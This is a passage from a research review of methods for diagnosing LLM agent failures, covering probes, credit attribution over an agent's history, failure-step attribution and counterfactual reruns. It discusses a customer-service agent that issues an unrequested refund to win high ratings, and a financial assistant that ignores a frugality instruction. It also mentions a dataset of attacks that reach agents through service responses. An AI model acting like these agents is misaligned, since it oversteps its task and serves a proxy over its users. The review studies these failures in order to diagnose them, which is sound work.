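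The researchers also took cases in which the model had invented an element beginning with "Search" and added noise to different parts of the prompt to find which part was responsible. Noise in the list of available actions reduced the average probability of "Search" to 0.325, while noise in the task description left it at 0.672. Restoring the original activity in the network's last layer recovered 0.360 of the lost probability, but this does not help locate the cause, because the last layer directly determines the next word and some recovery is expected. The list clearly mattered, but the experiment did not show which of its properties led the model to invent a search box.

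The relevant part of the input also varied between steps. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover its name from the record of past actions when noise obscured the list. A test that disturbed only the list would therefore not reveal the list's importance in those steps.

Comparing matched runs was difficult too. When the researchers deleted the agent's chosen action from the list of valid actions, the agent hallucinated in only 38% of cases. At the next step, it chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time. By then the agent was often on a different page in each run, so copying activity from one run into the other would have changed much more than the cause under study.

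The evidence therefore does not show whether the computation is distributed or the methods are weak. It comes from one fairly small model and one kind of failure, and the failures may not all have the same cause. A more informative test would be to plant a known fault in a web agent and check whether the methods find it. If they missed a fault confined to a few components, their failure on natural hallucinations would be weak evidence about how those hallucinations arise.

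### When the agent commits itself

One of the probes could predict a hallucination before the model had written anything. Given a randomly chosen hallucinated action and a randomly chosen valid one, it ranked the hallucinated one as riskier 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has already committed to an action. The probe might instead be detecting pages on which the agent tends to fail, such as those without a search box. Steering at this point fixed at most 41.5% of the hallucinations and broke 10.8% of valid actions, so the information there has some effect on behaviour but only limited control over it.

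Other researchers follow such signals over many steps. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains probes to distinguish success from failure at each step, because the final result does not show where the agent went wrong. It labels each step by sampling many continuations of the run from that point and scoring their results. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines models that repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with an opponent. It reports that the models maintain and update beliefs as they reason, and that their irrational choices are often associated with settling too early on a hypothesis, which then reinforces itself. A faulty decision of this kind may not begin at any single step.

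### Crediting parts of the agent's history

An investigator can ask which parts of the record led to an action without looking inside the network. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that is asked about a late parcel and immediately issues a refund. Nothing has technically failed, and the customer may be pleased, but the agent did not do what it was asked. The paper traces the refund to a stored memory of high ratings after earlier refunds.

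Their method reveals the record to the model one part at a time and measures how likely the action becomes. If C₁ to Cᵢ are the parts revealed so far and a is the action, the credit for part i is

gᵢ = ln p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − ln p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the probability of a refund is 0.02 after the customer's question, 0.40 after the memory and 0.50 after the delivery report. The memory gets a credit of ln(0.40/0.02) ≈ 3.00, and the delivery report gets ln(0.50/0.40) ≈ 0.22. These credits depend on the order of the inputs. If the delivery report had repeated the memory's hint, it would have received little credit because the memory came first.

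The method then examines the sentences within an influential part. It adds the fall in log probability when a sentence is missing to a score for how well the sentence supports the action by itself:

[ln p(a | all) − ln p(a | all but s)] + [ln p(a | s) − ln p(a | all)].

The probability given the full record cancels out, so the score is ln p(a | s) − ln p(a | all but s). If the refund has a probability of 0.3 given the sentence alone and 0.1 given everything else, the score is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A sentence that matters only in combination with others may get a low score, because it has little effect by itself.

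Qian and colleagues tested the method mainly on eight cases of their own, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair, and the method gives the most credit to a user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. These cases show that the method can give sensible explanations, but not how often it would for ordinary agents.

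### Finding the step that caused a failure

Automated diagnosis usually starts with the record of a finished run and looks for the step that caused the failure. Language models have not been very reliable at reading the record and picking that step. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnosing with Insights* that the best model they tested this way, GPT-5.1 from November 2025, was right only 18.15% of the time. Newer models may do better.

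AgentScope first converts the record of a run into a graph of steps and dependencies. It then checks the steps for specific kinds of error, such as an action that contradicts the reasoning before it, and chooses the error that best explains the failure. On a public collection of 184 annotated failures, its accuracy ranged from 25.4% to 77.8% for automatically generated agent systems, and from 22.4% to 34.5% for hand-built ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also narrows the search, by detecting unusual parts of a record before a language model reads it. This improved accuracy at finding the responsible step by 7.7%.

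Failures are hard to trace partly because researchers define the responsible step differently. If an agent misreads a price at step 2, skips a chance to check it at step 5 and reports it at step 8, an annotator looking for the first mistake would choose step 2. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns the failure into a success, which could be true of all three. Bi and colleagues point out that capable agents often repair early mistakes, so the first error may be unrelated to the final failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also notes that step-by-step annotations are expensive and often ambiguous.

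Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Reading a finished record cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. In a collection of attacks on agents, for example, they found that 84.9% of successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered their attacks this way. The first figure therefore mostly reflected the makeup of the collection, not a special danger in such responses.

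### Running the agent again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to save the agent and its surroundings partway through a run, change only the suspected part of the history and let the agent continue. Researchers might correct an error, insert one, replace the history with harmless text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. In one experiment they cite, researchers moved identical false claims from a model's own thoughts to messages from users, tools or memory. The model then corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

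Editing the history isolates the effect of what the agent reads, which may differ from the effect of what happened. Suppose an agent deletes a file at step 3 and later fails because the file is gone. Removing the deletion from the record would not bring the file back, and might confuse the agent. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the researcher would have to restart the run from before step 3.

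Restarting an agent exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued each with fixed rules instead of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference. The final score was the same in all the runs, so comparing only the scores would not have revealed the problem.

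Chance can also mislead a researcher who reruns an agent that chooses actions at random. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success from a certain step, whatever it does there. If a researcher tries five replacements and blames the step when at least one succeeds, the chance of blaming it wrongly is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. *CausalFlow* avoids some of these errors by repeating steps deterministically where it can. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead resamples a step many times and measures how the distribution of results changes. It also uses Shapley values to detect steps that interact, according to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026). But *Causal Agent Replay* was tested on synthetic examples with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is uncertain.

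A proposed cause can also be tested on new tasks. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) take a failure, such as finishing a calculation without saving the required file, and build new tasks that could trigger the same mistake with different data or file formats. They attribute the failure to the agent's general behaviour if they have tested at least three such tasks and the mistake recurs in at least two thirds of them. Across 22 combinations of models and supporting software, they collected 1,244 failures and grouped them into 536 descriptions. Human reviewers accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures. Testing for recurrence separates habitual mistakes from isolated ones, which helps engineers decide whether to change the agent or investigate the particular task. However, the descriptions don't explain why the agent behaves as it does. It might omit a file because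 it lost track of the requirement or because it wrongly treated the file as already saved.

### From the step to the mechanism

When one model fills every role, even correctly identifying the step that caused a failure leaves the mechanism unknown. Each step comes from a complete run through the network, during which the model may read the page, predict what each action would do, value the results and choose. Replacing the step overrides all of these at once. If we replace "type into the search box" with "click Shop" and the web agent finds the car, we have shown that trying to use a nonexistent search box caused the failure. We still don't know whether the model wrongly represented the page as having a search box or chose to search without using the page's contents. The same weights also run at every step, so a single fault can cause mistakes throughout the record.

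In the refund case, an investigator could begin to separate the roles by changing one thing at a time. The memory of high ratings might lead the agent to predict that a refund will please the customer, and the agent might then value a high rating too much. To change the prediction, the investigator could restart the agent from the same point with a memory in which refunds for late parcels earned low ratings. To change the value, the investigator could keep the original memory and tell the agent that ratings no longer matter. If either change stopped the refund, the agent would be combining a prediction with a value, like agents 1 and 2 in the gambling example. If neither did, it might be copying what it had done before.

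Like devaluation, these tests would not show which part of the network handles the prediction or the value. An agent can also represent a value that has little influence on its choices. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) calls this "value-policy dissociation" and studies it by intervening on representations of value in agents that navigate or shop online.

To look for the mechanism, a researcher could restart the agent at the responsible step, change its internal activity instead of its text, and compare only the next action. The altered and unaltered runs would then start from the same page and record, giving the matched input that Aghzal and colleagues could not get by deleting actions from the list. The result would apply only to that step, so the researcher would have to repeat the test at other steps to find out whether the same mechanism causes the agent's other failures.
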